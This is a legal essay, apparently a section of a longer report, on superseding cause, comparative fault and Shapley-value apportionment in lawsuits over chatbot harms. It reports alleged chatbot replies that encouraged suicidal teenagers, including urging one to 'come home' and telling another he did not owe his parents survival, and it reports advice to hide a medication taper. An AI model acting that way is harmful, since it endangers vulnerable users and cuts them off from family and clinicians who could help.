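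A later act that ends an earlier wrongdoer's liability is called a superseding cause. Most later acts don't qualify. The legal scholar William Prosser, whom the California Court of Appeal quotes, described the issue as whether the later act was so abnormal, and so "external, foreign and unrelated" to the defendant's conduct, that it should relieve the defendant of liability. Prosser insisted that this is a question of policy and that courts only confuse it by discussing it in the language of causation.

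Goldberg and Zipursky think courts do treat a defendant who enables someone else's wrong differently from one who injures a person directly, and that the Restatement's drafters recommend a new rule while purporting to describe the old one. They also object to the drafters' reason for moving these decisions from judges to juries. The drafters feared that judges were taking cases away from juries on spurious grounds, but nobody had systematically studied whether they were. The dispute bears directly on chatbots, because developers nearly always contribute to harm by enabling something a user did.

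### Why suicide used to break the chain

For a long time, suicide was the clearest example of a superseding cause. Courts attributed the death to the person's own decision, whatever the defendant had done, and the family recovered nothing. The leading American case dates from 1881.

*Tate* reopened the question in California. Justin Tate's widow and children alleged that the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates in order to humiliate him, and that he became mentally disturbed and took his own life. One count alleged that the defendants acted intentionally, the other that they acted negligently. The judges suspected that the old rule came largely from English criminal law, which had treated suicide as a felony and punished it by confiscating the dead person's goods. Suicide had never been a crime in California, so they felt free to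 reconsider the rule. They let the family amend its complaint, and they set out a different rule for each count.

For negligence, the California Court of Appeal kept the old rule but made an exception. The family loses if the person understood what he was doing and had the power to refrain, but it can win if the defendant's negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. The court relied on section 455 of the first Restatement, which the Institute kept in the Restatement (Second). That section makes a negligent defendant liable for what a person does to himself during a "delirium or insanity" that the negligence brought about, if the person couldn't grasp the nature of the act or couldn't resist the impulse. Some earlier courts had denied recovery whenever the dead person "knew what he was doing". The Court of Appeal thought that test too narrow in light of modern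 knowledge of mental illness, because someone can know what he is doing and still be unable to stop.

A long delay does not defeat such a claim. The judges drew support from pension cases about injured firemen, including one in which the suicide came about nine years after the injury. They left open whether a truly voluntary suicide should end liability if the defendant could reasonably have foreseen it.

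### A lower threshold in England

*Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd* (2008) came before the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court. Thomas Corr suffered severe head injuries when machinery malfunctioned at work. He developed post-traumatic stress and worsening depression, and took his own life six years after the accident. His employer admitted responsibility for the accident but argued that the death was too remote from it.

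The Lords ruled for his widow. Lord Bingham accepted that Corr was not insane by the criminal law's definition, but added "nor was he fully responsible". Corr would not have acted as he did without the injury, and his illness had impaired his capacity to make reasoned judgments about his future, so Lord Bingham did not regard the death as a voluntary, informed decision. According to the summary in the legal database i-law, the employer could foresee depression, possibly severe, so it did not need to foresee the precise form the consequences would take. The same summary gives fairness as the reason a later act can break the chain of causation, and Lord Bingham saw nothing unfair in holding this employer responsible for the consequences of its breach. The Lords did not reduce the damages for Corr's own act, although the Law Gazette reports that one of them would have taken off 20 percent.

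If a person's judgment was badly impaired but they could still have refrained from suicide, their family would probably lose a negligence claim under *Tate* but might well win under *Corr*. The English approach in *Corr* seems closer to how depression works, since depression rarely removes all control. It also makes outcomes harder to predict, because courts must decide how much impairment is enough for the defendant to remain liable.

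In both cases, though, the defendant's wrong had to produce the mental state. This is a serious obstacle for families if the user was already depressed before using the chatbot. They would have to show that the conversations made the illness worse, or turned passing thoughts into an impulse the user could no longer resist. The old rule that a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him may help, since the victim's unusual fragility is not a defense. But families would still have to show that the replies did some of the damage. Several months of the user's messages could be good evidence on this point for either side.

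### Special relationships and the Nally case

The exception for special relationships is based on what the defendant had undertaken to do. A psychiatric hospital that admits a suicidal patient has a duty to guard against suicide, so it would be odd if the patient's suicide excused the hospital's failure to prevent it. The California Court of Appeal cited hospital cases of this kind, as well as cases under statutes that make saloonkeepers liable to a drinker's family. In some of those cases, saloonkeepers were liable for suicides even though the drinking was neither the sole nor the principal cause.

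The Supreme Court of California's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) is the most important case for chatbots on how far this extends beyond hospitals, because it concerned people who talked with a suicidal young man but were not therapists. Kenneth Nally, 24, had discussed his troubles with several pastors of a large Protestant church. After he survived an overdose, he told two of them in hospital that he was sorry he had not succeeded. They didn't pass this on, apparently assuming that the staff knew his condition. A psychiatrist recommended a psychiatric hospital, but Nally and his parents resisted the idea. Eleven days before his death, he asked a pastor whether Christians who die by suicide are still saved. The pastor replied that a person once saved is always saved, but that it would be wrong to think in such terms. Nally's parents sued, arguing that the pastors should have referred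 him to a professional.

They lost at the first step, duty, so the court never had to decide whether the suicide was a superseding cause. The majority held that foreseeing a suicide is not enough to create a duty to prevent it. California courts had imposed that duty only where a special relationship existed, such as between a hospital and a patient in its care. The pastors had no control over Nally's surroundings, and five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined him in his last weeks. The majority also worried that a duty to refer would stifle unpaid and religious counselling and discourage people from confiding in anyone.

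Justice Kaufman agreed that the parents should lose but thought the pastors did owe a duty. The church employed about 50 counsellors, and its training guide listed suicide and schizophrenia among the problems they could handle. He thought people who invite a suicidal person to rely on them must at least advise that person to see a doctor. These pastors had done so several times, so he found no breach. The majority left room for his view in a footnote, where it did not rule out liability for counsellors who "hold themselves out as professionals".

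A developer can use much of this reasoning. It has no custody of its users and cannot see what is in their homes, and under *Nally*, knowing that some of them are suicidal does not by itself create a duty to intervene. But several of the majority's reasons don't apply to chatbots. A chatbot subscription is a commercial service, and no freedom of religion is at stake. Also, the parents mainly complained that the pastors had failed to refer their son, whereas many of the chatbot suits are about what the chatbot wrote.

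Section 37 of the Restatement (Third) treats that difference as basic. People normally owe a duty of care when their own conduct created a risk, but not when they merely failed to protect someone from other dangers. *Nally* is therefore a stronger defence against a claim that the developer should have alerted someone than against a claim that the model's replies encouraged the user.

### When the defendant meant to cause distress

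The judges in *Tate* did not allow the superseding-cause defence for the intentional count. If a defendant intends to cause serious mental distress, succeeds, and the distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, the family has a claim, even if the person could have refrained or the defendant could not have foreseen the death. The law is stricter with people who set out to do harm, and they have a weak case for escaping liability because the harm was worse than they expected.

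Few chatbot claims will fit that rule, because a company that wants people to keep using its product is unlikely to intend to make them suffer. Recklessness is the more plausible argument. The Supreme Court of California included "reckless disregard" of the probability of causing emotional distress in the elements of intentional infliction of emotional distress, along with conduct outrageous enough to exceed what a civilised community tolerates. A family would need to show what people at the company knew and chose to ignore. The wording of the model's reply wouldn't be enough, because it isn't evidence of anyone's state of mind.

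### Crimes by the user and misuse that the maker could foresee

If a user deliberately attacks someone else, the victim has made no choice that could end the developer's liability, so the developer will point to the attacker's choice instead. It will start from the general rule that nobody has a duty to prevent a third person from harming another.

Special relationships also limit this rule. In *Tarasoff*, which it later discussed in *Nally*, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows that a patient is likely to injure someone, and can readily discover who, must use reasonable care to protect that person. The duty doesn't require a therapist to reveal a patient's confidences when the only danger is suicide. If a court ever compared a developer to a therapist, a threat against a named person would be a stronger ground for a duty to warn than a risk of suicide.

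A third party's crime does not automatically end a defendant's liability if the defendant's own carelessness increased the danger. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) summarised a lower court's reasoning on this point in a case about a cab passenger who attacked the driver and then a man who came to help. Under that reasoning, a defendant remains liable despite an intentional crime if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was among the risks to be expected from the defendant's conduct.

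Product law similarly requires a maker to allow for misuse it can reasonably foresee, such as people standing on chairs. After terrorists bombed a group of buildings, however, the owner sued the company that had made the fertilizer used in the bomb, and a federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1999 because the company owed no duty and was not a proximate cause. Goldberg and Zipursky use the case to criticize the Restatement. They argue that under sections 19, 34 and 37, a fertilizer company that took too few precautions could owe damages to every victim, because it knows that determined terrorists can turn its product into a bomb. They consider that result plainly at odds with the law as courts apply it.

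Foreseeability is hard to apply here because it depends on how specifically we describe the event. Any company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will commit violence. If that were enough, a user's violent act would never end the developer's liability. The fertilizer company sold bags to strangers and learned nothing more about them, whereas a chatbot developer has the conversation on its own servers, and in some cases its staff may have read it. A court could reasonably treat "some user will attack someone" as too general to support liability, and "this user has described a plan to attack this person" as specific enough.

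English lawyers have reached a roughly similar position. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes opinions on how English law applies to new technology, has issued a statement on AI harms. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the developer should have prevented the misuse. The second exception largely leaves open when a developer is liable.

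### Is a chatbot different from a book?

Legal academics Kevin Frazier, Brian Frye, Michael Goodyear and Jess Miers argue in Techdirt's *Human Problems* that suicide has no single cause, and that the link between a general-purpose tool and one person's death is usually too weak to count as proximate cause. They see the chatbot lawsuits as the latest in a series of attempts to blame new media for the deaths and crimes of young people, after parents and politicians blamed comics, heavy metal and video games.

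Their main example is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character. He had shown signs of anxiety and depression, was badly short of sleep, and had access to a gun at home. When he had raised suicide with the chatbot earlier, the system promptly halted the exchange.

A chatbot differs from a book or a song because it writes for one person, in response to what that person has just written. A book has the same words for every reader, and its publisher never learns who is reading. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces some of Setzer's messages from a court's opinion. When he wrote that the world was cruel and that he was meaningless in it, he was asked to stay loyal to the chatbot. Just before his death he asked what it would say if he could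 come home right now, and it urged him to. In the Raine case, Ayanian reports, the complaint alleges that when the boy worried that his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT told him he did not owe them survival.

Each side's argument is weaker than it first appears. A court shouldn't reject proximate cause just because a death had many causes. Every harm does, and the saloonkeepers were liable although drink was only one of several. The argument belongs at the earlier step, factual cause. If Setzer would have died anyway, the family loses there, before proximate cause comes up. The four academics also say that research has not established a direct causal link between heavy technology use and suicidal thoughts. That is relevant to what a jury should infer about Setzer, but it can't settle the matter, since a study could find no effect on average users even if one conversation did great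 damage to one person.

The suicide rule supports the argument that the user acted freely, and that argument is strongest where a negligence claim has to meet the test in *Tate*. A chatbot's ability to reply does not refute it, since the pastors in *Nally* also replied, in person, and had no duty to prevent Nally's suicide. The conversation does affect foreseeability, because a user who writes about wanting to die has revealed the danger. The halted exchanges in Setzer's case therefore help both sides. They show that a safeguard worked and that the company's system had detected the subject of suicide in his messages. His family could then argue that later replies deepened his distress until he could not resist it, but they would need evidence of his mental state beyond the transcript. The transcript is ambiguous because "come home", read literally, doesn't mention death.

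The outcome depends largely on which test a court uses. Under the Restatement's risk standard, a reply that encourages a suicidal user is careless because the user may die, so the death falls within the risk and does not end the developer's liability. The traditional rule treats the same death as ending liability unless an exception applies. A California appeal has moved some way towards the Restatement's standard. In *Green v. Healthcare Services* (2021), discussed in Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient’s suicide may not assert* (2026), a drug rehabilitation centre that could reasonably have foreseen a patient's suicide could not rely on it as a superseding cause. The patient had written that he would be suicidal if he left. But the centre had admitted him for treatment, a much closer relationship than most developers have with their users.

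### The running example at the gate

Bad medical advice is an easier case. The reply in the running example was unsafe because a user who followed it might stop her medicine without supervision and get hurt, and that is what happened. Her failure to consult a doctor was foreseeable, since safe replies direct users to the prescriber because many would not go otherwise. She is like the inattentive driver at the crossing, with the missing warning in place of the silent horn. She didn't intend any injury, so the suicide rule does not apply. Both causes pass the proximate cause test, and a jury then compares the parties' fault for the full $1,000,000.

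The developer also can't limit its liability to injuries the reply would have caused by itself. If an injury required both the faulty reply and the user's carelessness, the carelessness is not a superseding cause, because it is the kind of carelessness that made the reply dangerous.

The outcome could change if a pharmacist saw the schedule and told the user plainly that it could put her in hospital, and she followed it anyway. A judge who favours the older approach might say that her informed choice superseded the reply. Under section 34, the injury would still be the one that the reply risked, and a jury would probably assign her a large share of the fault. If she stopped the medicine in order to injure herself, the developer would have the free-act defence from *Tate*, unless one of its exceptions applied.

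The defence is also weaker if the chatbot recommended the careless act. If the Wan family can prove that ChatGPT advised their daughter to hide the taper, OpenAI could hardly call her silence "external, foreign and unrelated" to the chatbot's replies.

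## Comparative fault: how courts and juries set percentages

If the developer's and the user's conduct both pass the proximate cause test, someone has to decide how much of the $1,000,000 the developer pays. For most of the history of negligence law, an injured person whose own carelessness contributed to the injury at all recovered nothing. Lawyers usually trace this rule, called contributory negligence, to an English decision of 1809. Under it, the careless user in the running example would get nothing, even from a developer far more careless than she was.

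### From all or nothing to percentages

In November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street, and a taxi that had driven through a yellow light at about 30 miles an hour hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li recovered nothing. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), the Supreme Court of California abolished the rule that barred negligent claimants from recovering anything. The judges reasoned that if liability depends on fault, it should be in proportion to fault. They also considered that juries, as trial lawyers knew, often ignored the rule and divided fault haphazardly by giving careless claimants a reduced sum.

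The replacement, comparative fault, comes in two forms. The pure form reduces the damages by the claimant's percentage of fault, however high it is. The modified form does the same up to a threshold of about half, beyond which the claimant gets nothing. Supporters of a threshold argue on moral grounds that a person mostly to blame for an accident should not collect from someone less to blame. The California judges chose the pure form because they thought a threshold only moved the old rule's unfairness to a different place. They quoted William Prosser's objection that a claimant with 49 percent of the fault would recover 51 percent of the damages, while one with 50 percent would recover nothing. Wisconsin, long the leading modified state, had seen numerous appeals over whether the two sides were equally negligent.

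Florida's supreme court adopted the pure form in 1973, in a decision the California judges relied on, but the state's legislature switched to the modified form in 2023, as a Florida Senate summary explains. Under the Florida Statutes' *Comparative fault* (2025), a person who is more than 50 percent at fault for their own harm recovers nothing. The National Law Review's *Florida’s New Tort Reform Package* counts 34 other states with some version of the modified rule. Only Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and Washington, D.C. keep the old bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault*.

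In the running example, the user would receive:

| User's share of the fault | Contributory negligence | Pure form (California) | Modified form (Florida) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent | $0 | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| 50 percent | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 55 percent | $0 | $450,000 | $0 |

In states whose threshold also excludes a claimant who is exactly half at fault, the $500,000 in the last column would be zero.

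In California, each additional percentage point of fault costs the user $10,000, but in Florida the step from 50 to 51 percent costs her $500,000. No known method of dividing fault is accurate to one point. The counterfactual measures, rescaled to add up to one, gave the user 44 to 47 percent of the fault. A Florida jury that used them would award her more than half of the damages, but if it judged her carelessness slightly more harshly, she would get nothing.

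If Florida law applies, the threshold could determine the outcome of a case like the one brought by the Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed his treatment for a pulmonary embolism. The statute exempts medical negligence claims from the threshold, so a patient who was 60 percent at fault could still recover 40 percent of the damages from a careless doctor. The same patient would get nothing from a developer whose chatbot had given the same advice, unless a court treated the developer as a provider of medical care.

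### Comparing a person with a product

A family that sues over a chatbot may claim strict product liability as well as negligence. Strict liability doesn't depend on the developer's fault, so a court applying comparative fault seems to have nothing to compare with the user's fault.

The Supreme Court of California addressed comparative fault in *Daly v. General Motors Corp.* (1978), a case about a car door. Kirk Daly, a 36-year-old lawyer, hit a metal divider on a Los Angeles freeway at 50 to 70 miles an hour. The door of his Opel opened, and he was thrown out and killed. His family argued that the exposed push button on the door latch was a design defect, and that he would have had only minor injuries if he had stayed in the car. The defendants replied that Daly had been drunk and had used neither the shoulder harness nor the door lock.

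Opponents of comparison argued that it would mix oil and water. The majority conceded that in such a case a jury isn't really comparing two people's conduct, and suggested that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might be a better name than comparative fault. But they thought a fair result mattered more than consistent vocabulary. The family still would not have to prove negligence, and would lose only the part of the damages that resulted from Daly's own carelessness.

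The other objection was that manufacturers would have less reason to make safe products if careless customers received less. The majority thought the effect would be small, partly because a manufacturer can't assume that the person its product injures will be careless. That answer is weaker for chatbots. Suppose 1,000 users in the running example receive the unsafe reply, and half of them are careless. The 500 careful users would suffer about 100 injuries and the 500 careless ones about 300, so three quarters of the claims would come from careless people. If juries put 30 percent of the fault on each of them, the developer's bill would fall from $400 million to $310 million. Most of the incentive remains, but the reduction applies mainly to the users for whom an unsafe reply is most dangerous.

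Before *Daly*, a manufacturer could benefit from making a defect obvious, because a user who knowingly took an unreasonable risk with a defective product had no claim. California juries now weigh that risk-taking as part of the user's fault. A developer whose chatbot warns that it may be wrong can use the warning to argue for a larger reduction in damages, but the warning alone doesn't defeat the claim. A developer that argues the user released it from its duty of care in the terms of service is relying on a separate form of assumption of risk, which *Li* did not merge into comparative fault.

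The choice between the two claims can matter even more in places that still have contributory negligence. Bloomberg Law notes that contributory negligence is generally not a defence to strict liability. If the state recognises strict liability for products, a careless user there might recover full damages on a product claim and nothing on a negligence claim.

### What goes into a percentage

Section 8 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* lists two factors for assigning percentages when several people share responsibility. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether they were aware of the risk or indifferent to it, and whether they intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The comments to Section 8 also allow a jury to consider how unreasonable the conduct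 was and each person's abilities and disabilities.

For the user who stopped her medicine, the first factor depends on whether the chatbot's earlier replies, the package leaflet or a pharmacist had warned her that stopping was dangerous, and whether she had a doctor she could afford to ask. It also requires evidence about the developer, such as whether its testers had seen the model give similar schedules and what they did about it. On the second factor, an expert could tell the jury that the probability of necessity is 83 percent for the unsafe reply and 67 percent for her carelessness.

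Section 8 has no formula for combining the two factors. Suppose the causal evidence alone would lead a jury to assign 55 percent to the developer and 45 percent to the user, but the jury also finds that the user had read a clear warning and the developer had no notice of the problem. The jury could reasonably lower the developer's share to 40 percent, or to 30. The drafters accept that jurors can't precisely compare different kinds of wrongdoing, such as negligence and strict liability, but expect them to reach a division anyway, since juries routinely weigh things that have no common measure.

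Canadian courts avoid part of this difficulty by leaving out causal strength. According to the UBC Wiki's *Torts/Apportionment of liability*, they apportion liability by blameworthiness, meaning how far each party departed from the standard of care. An expert's figures of 83 and 67 percent would help show that both acts were causes but wouldn't affect the split. The user's share would therefore depend almost entirely on what a reasonable user would have done, which is hard to determine because users of AI models have few settled habits.

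The California judges in *Li* expected jurors to struggle with setting percentages and to be tempted by a "quotient verdict", in which each juror writes down a number and the jury adopts the average. They proposed guidelines for the jury and special verdicts, which require it to answer specific questions, such as each party's percentage, instead of announcing a single sum. A court can then see how the jury divided responsibility and check that the percentages add up to 100, but it can't tell from the verdict whether 40 percent was a better answer than 30. The Shapley value, discussed next, is an attempt to replace this judgment with a formula.

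### When one of the parties cannot pay

If there are other defendants besides the developer, the court also has to decide who bears the loss when one of them can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect the full award, reduced for their own fault, from any one defendant, who can then try to recover the others' shares. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own percentage, and the injured person bears the loss if one of them can't pay.

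The Supreme Court of California (1978) kept joint and several liability after *Li* in a case about multiple defendants. Voters later made an exception for non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and grief, not medical bills and lost wages. Under that exception, now section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, liability is several only, meaning each defendant is liable just for its own share, according to USLegal's summary. Florida has gone further and made all liability in negligence and product cases several.

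Suppose that a small company built the medical app in the running example on the developer's model. A jury puts 30 percent of the fault on the user, 50 percent on the developer and 20 percent on the app operator, which is bankrupt. Of the $1,000,000 in damages, $400,000 is economic and $600,000 is non-economic. The user would collect:

| Rule | From the developer | Loss from the bankruptcy |
| --- | --- | --- |
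| Joint and several liability for everything | $700,000 | $0 |
| California | $580,000 | $120,000 |
| Several liability (Florida) | $500,000 | $200,000 |

The California figure is 70 percent of the economic damages ($280,000) plus the developer's own half of the non-economic damages ($300,000). In a wrongful death case involving a teenager with no earnings, most of the damages are likely to be non-economic, so California's exception would cover most of the award.

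Several liability also gives a developer a reason to blame people whom the family has not sued. Under the Florida Statutes, a defendant can ask the jury to assign fault to a "nonparty" if it identifies that person as specifically as it can and proves their fault at trial. A developer could name a therapist, a parent or another chatbot company. Each percentage point of fault the jury assigns to a nonparty reduces what the developer pays, and the family cannot recover that share unless it can sue the nonparty too. This is the reverse of the "liability sink" problem, since the blame moves away from the parties to the case.

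The effect is largest when the user has deliberately hurt someone else. A jury will usually put most of the fault on the attacker, who may be dead, in prison or without assets. If the jury assigned 80 percent to the attacker and 20 percent to the developer, a victim with $1,000,000 in damages would recover only $200,000 from the developer under several liability. Section 14 of the apportionment Restatement would also make the developer liable for the attacker's share, but only if the developer was at fault for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of that attack. A developer that ignored a threat against a named person fits that description better than one whose model answered a general question about weapons.

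### Children, mental illness and self-harm

A jury normally compares the injured person's conduct with that of a reasonable adult. *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a Supreme Court of New Jersey decision, explains that children and people with mental illness have to take only the care they are capable of. A court presumes that a child under seven can't be negligent, although a defendant can try to prove otherwise. This lower standard reduces a person's share of fault but doesn't necessarily remove it, so a depressed user who could still have recognised a dangerous answer might bear 10 percent instead of 30.

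Marilyn Cowan, a nurse, was in hospital after her second overdose in three months when she jumped from a second-storey window and permanently injured her back. A jury awarded her $600,000. The defendants, two doctors and a nurse, appealed because the trial judge had refused to let the jury consider Cowan's negligence. Their expert had testified that she was playing a dangerous game to manipulate others and was not trying to die.

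The judges upheld the award because these defendants had a duty to prevent her from harming herself, so they could not use her self-harm as a defence. It therefore didn't matter whether she was capable of more self-control. The judges did not rule that a mentally ill person can never be at fault. A dissent in the Supreme Court of New Jersey objected that the jury could have believed the defence expert and treated the jump as a calculated gesture.

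The majority took its principle from an earlier product case, in which a worker was injured by an industrial machine that lacked safety devices. The worker's carelessness did not count because it was "the very eventuality the safety devices were designed to guard against". A court could extend this reasoning to chatbots in cases well beyond suicide. In the running example, the user's failure to ask a doctor would then be no defence, and she would recover the full $1,000,000. In *Daly*, however, the California majority was willing to count a driver's carelessness against him even though the latch was supposed to keep him in the car. A developer would argue that *Cowan* and the machine case concern people under close medical care or at work, who have little choice about relying on someone else's precautions.

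*Cowan* can also lead to a very different result from a case where the patient was not in custody. In *Mulhern v. Catholic Health Initiatives* (2011), an Iowa case, a 40-year-old executive left hospital after a suicide attempt, declined a day-treatment programme and died by suicide about three weeks after the attempt. *The Applicability of Comparative-Negligence Defenses in Suicide Cases* reports that the jury put 90 percent of the fault on her and 5 percent each on the hospital and her doctor. Because her share was more than half, her family recovered nothing. If damages were $1,000,000, the family would have received $100,000 under the pure form with the same percentages, and the full $1,000,000 from a court that followed *Cowan*.

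The Iowa Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It held that people outside custody must take ordinary care for their own safety. It noted that she had been working well and had not called her doctor, and it worried that the opposite rule would lead hospitals to keep patients too long. Two justices dissented, arguing that suicide is an intentional act and so falls outside Iowa's statutory definition of fault. One of them also saw no reason why custody should change what "fault" means.

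*Patients' Responsibility for Their Suicidal Behavior* (Appelbaum, 2000) discusses a similar dispute in Illinois, where an appeals court thought a doctor should not be able to blame a depressed patient for acting "in a manner consistent with her disorder", but the state's supreme court disagreed. Appelbaum proposes judging the patient's earlier choices, such as refusing treatment, which she may have made while she could still have acted differently. This seems more sensible than asking whether a suicide was reasonable. In a chatbot case, the jury would focus on whether the user ignored offers of help or deliberately got round a safeguard. It would also have to consider whether the chatbot had influenced those choices, for example by discouraging the user from telling anyone.

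A chatbot user, like the patient in Iowa, is not in custody, so developers will cite that verdict. Families will answer that a company takes on part of the duty in *Cowan* when it trains its model to recognise suicidal users and advertises that it does.

English law has allowed a large reduction in damages even when the person who died was in the defendant's custody. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner hanged himself in his cell. The police knew he was a suicide risk, though a doctor had found no sign of mental illness. The House of Lords held the police liable because they had a duty to prevent the suicide, but reduced the damages by 50 percent. Lord Hoffmann thought it would be wrong to compensate the prisoner's partner as if the police had simply killed him.

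On these facts *Cowan* would probably allow no reduction, because it makes the claimant's capacity irrelevant once the defendant has a duty to prevent self-harm. In England, capacity still matters. The prisoner in *Reeves* was apparently of sound mind and bore half the responsibility, while most of the Lords in *Corr* made no deduction for a man whose depression had impaired his judgment. If a family sues over a chatbot in England, evidence of the user's illness may therefore affect both whether the developer is liable and how much it pays.

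### New rules written for AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the California Civil Code's *California § 1714.46* (2025).

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had succeeded, and gave a Canadian case as an example of an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could book a flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards. When he did, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" and that he should have followed its link to the correct policy. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments and awarded him $812.02.

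The airline's first argument is that the blame lies with something that can't pay, and the new law excludes it. Its second is ordinary comparative fault. Business groups feared that an early draft would block this second argument too, by preventing defendants from presenting evidence about the AI's behaviour. California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences remain. The final text allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and "the comparative fault of any other person or entity".

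In practice, a California jury should not have a separate percentage for the model. The law also applies to users, so someone who injures a third party after following a chatbot's plan can't argue in his defense that the chatbot acted on its own, but he can still argue that the developer was at fault.

The foreseeability exception may restore much of the defence a developer has lost. The developer can't argue that the model acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have predicted the reply, often using the same evidence. But the family can respond to a foreseeability argument with test results, complaints and earlier conversations, so the dispute is about what the company should have known rather than what kind of thing a model is.

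The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 13, a court may reduce or eliminate a company's liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. It may not reduce that liability because a third party also contributed. If a developer's defective model gave the unsafe schedule, the user's carelessness could reduce what the developer owes, but a doctor's missed warning could not. The developer would have to pay the user and then seek a contribution from the doctor under national law. In Florida, the court would subtract the doctor's percentage from the user's award.

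Article 13 has no 50 percent threshold, and it doesn't specify how national courts should calculate the reduction. Courts in two countries could therefore apply the directive to the same conversation and award different amounts.

Strict liability is likely to help a chatbot user less under English law. According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks strict liability is probably relevant only to AI inside physical products, such as household appliances. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice would then have to prove negligence. The Taskforce also thinks a company is not vicariously liable for its AI the way an employer is for an employee, because an AI is not a person. For false statements by chatbots, it suggests courts should look for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment, not in the output itself.

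That approach affects the percentages as well as liability. If the jury or judge compares the user's carelessness with the wording of one terrible reply, the developer looks very blameworthy. If they compare it with a testing programme that caught most such replies but missed this one, the developer's share may be much smaller. The share may instead be larger if an apparently minor error resulted from a decision to skip testing altogether.

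### How lay people divide blame with machines

American juries usually set these percentages, and jurors may not treat an AI as they would treat a person. In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado gave 298 online participants a story about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service. In one version she used an AI therapist, and in the other she phoned a helpline and spoke to a man. The therapist's manner was caring, scripted or uncaring. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the causal role and blame of the therapist, the founder who had designed the AI or trained the man, and the clinician who had recommended the service.

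Participants blamed the AI therapist about as much as the human one, however caring the therapist was. When an uncaring human therapist failed the patient, they blamed him far more than the founder who had trained him, but when an uncaring AI failed her, they blamed the AI and its designer about equally. One participant wrote that the founder should have trained the software better "before playing with people's lives".

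Overall, the parties in the AI version received modestly higher ratings for both cause and blame. The test statistics imply that, after allowing for the other factors, the choice between AI and human explained about 5 percent of the variation in causal ratings and 7 percent in blame ratings, while the therapist's level of empathy explained about 32 and 35 percent. If jurors react similarly, the tone of the transcript could influence their verdict far more than whether a machine wrote it.

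The results fit the California rule fairly well, since participants didn't accept the AI's role as an excuse for the designer. But Qiao and colleagues did not ask how much the patient herself was to blame, which a jury would have to decide. Participants also rated each party separately, so their ratings didn't have to add up to 100. A juror who would give both the AI and its designer a high score would have to combine them into one share for the developer.

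In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and colleagues (2020) asked participants to assign blame for crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control, one driving and the other able to intervene. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues warned that if juries set the standards for such cars, the law might not do enough to make the automated part safe.

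The running example also has two failures, so this result suggests that a jury might give the developer less than the 55 percent that the causal measures imply. But the bias may not carry over to a bad-advice case, because the human driver in the experiment had helped to kill a stranger, whereas the careless user is the person who got hurt, and jurors may sympathise with her. The experiment may be a better guide to cases where a chatbot's user injured someone else.

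Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that people who blame an AI are often reacting to a real failure, even though the AI can't be responsible for it. Someone who complains that "the system just did it" may be pointing to a lack of transparency, and someone who complains of being overruled may be pointing to a lack of human control. An injured user's lawyer could build on that reaction by showing the jury which company decision led to each complaint. The developer's lawyer would try to keep the jury focused on what the user could have done.

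## Shapley values: shares that add up to the whole

Game theory has a formula for the percentages that juries now set by judgment. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a group whose members achieve more together than separately, and economists later used it to divide shared costs. Damages are also a shared cost when several parties cause a harm together. Mu and Najib used the formula to split the blame for the crash at the snowy junction.

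### The formula

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives a number for every group of players. In the running example, the players are the user and the model, and v is the excess risk when only the members of that group fail:

- v(nobody) = 0
- v(user) = 0.08
- v(model) = 0.18
- v(user and model) = 0.58

A player's marginal contribution to a group is how much v rises when the player joins. The user's carelessness adds 0.08 if the reply is safe and 0.58 − 0.18 = 0.40 if it is unsafe. There is no more reason to treat one figure as her real contribution than the other, so Shapley's formula averages them.

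Imagine that the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and write down what each adds on arrival. A player's Shapley value is the average over all the orders. For player i in a game with n players, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Two players can arrive in only two orders:

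| Order | User adds | Model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User first | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Model first | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.34 |

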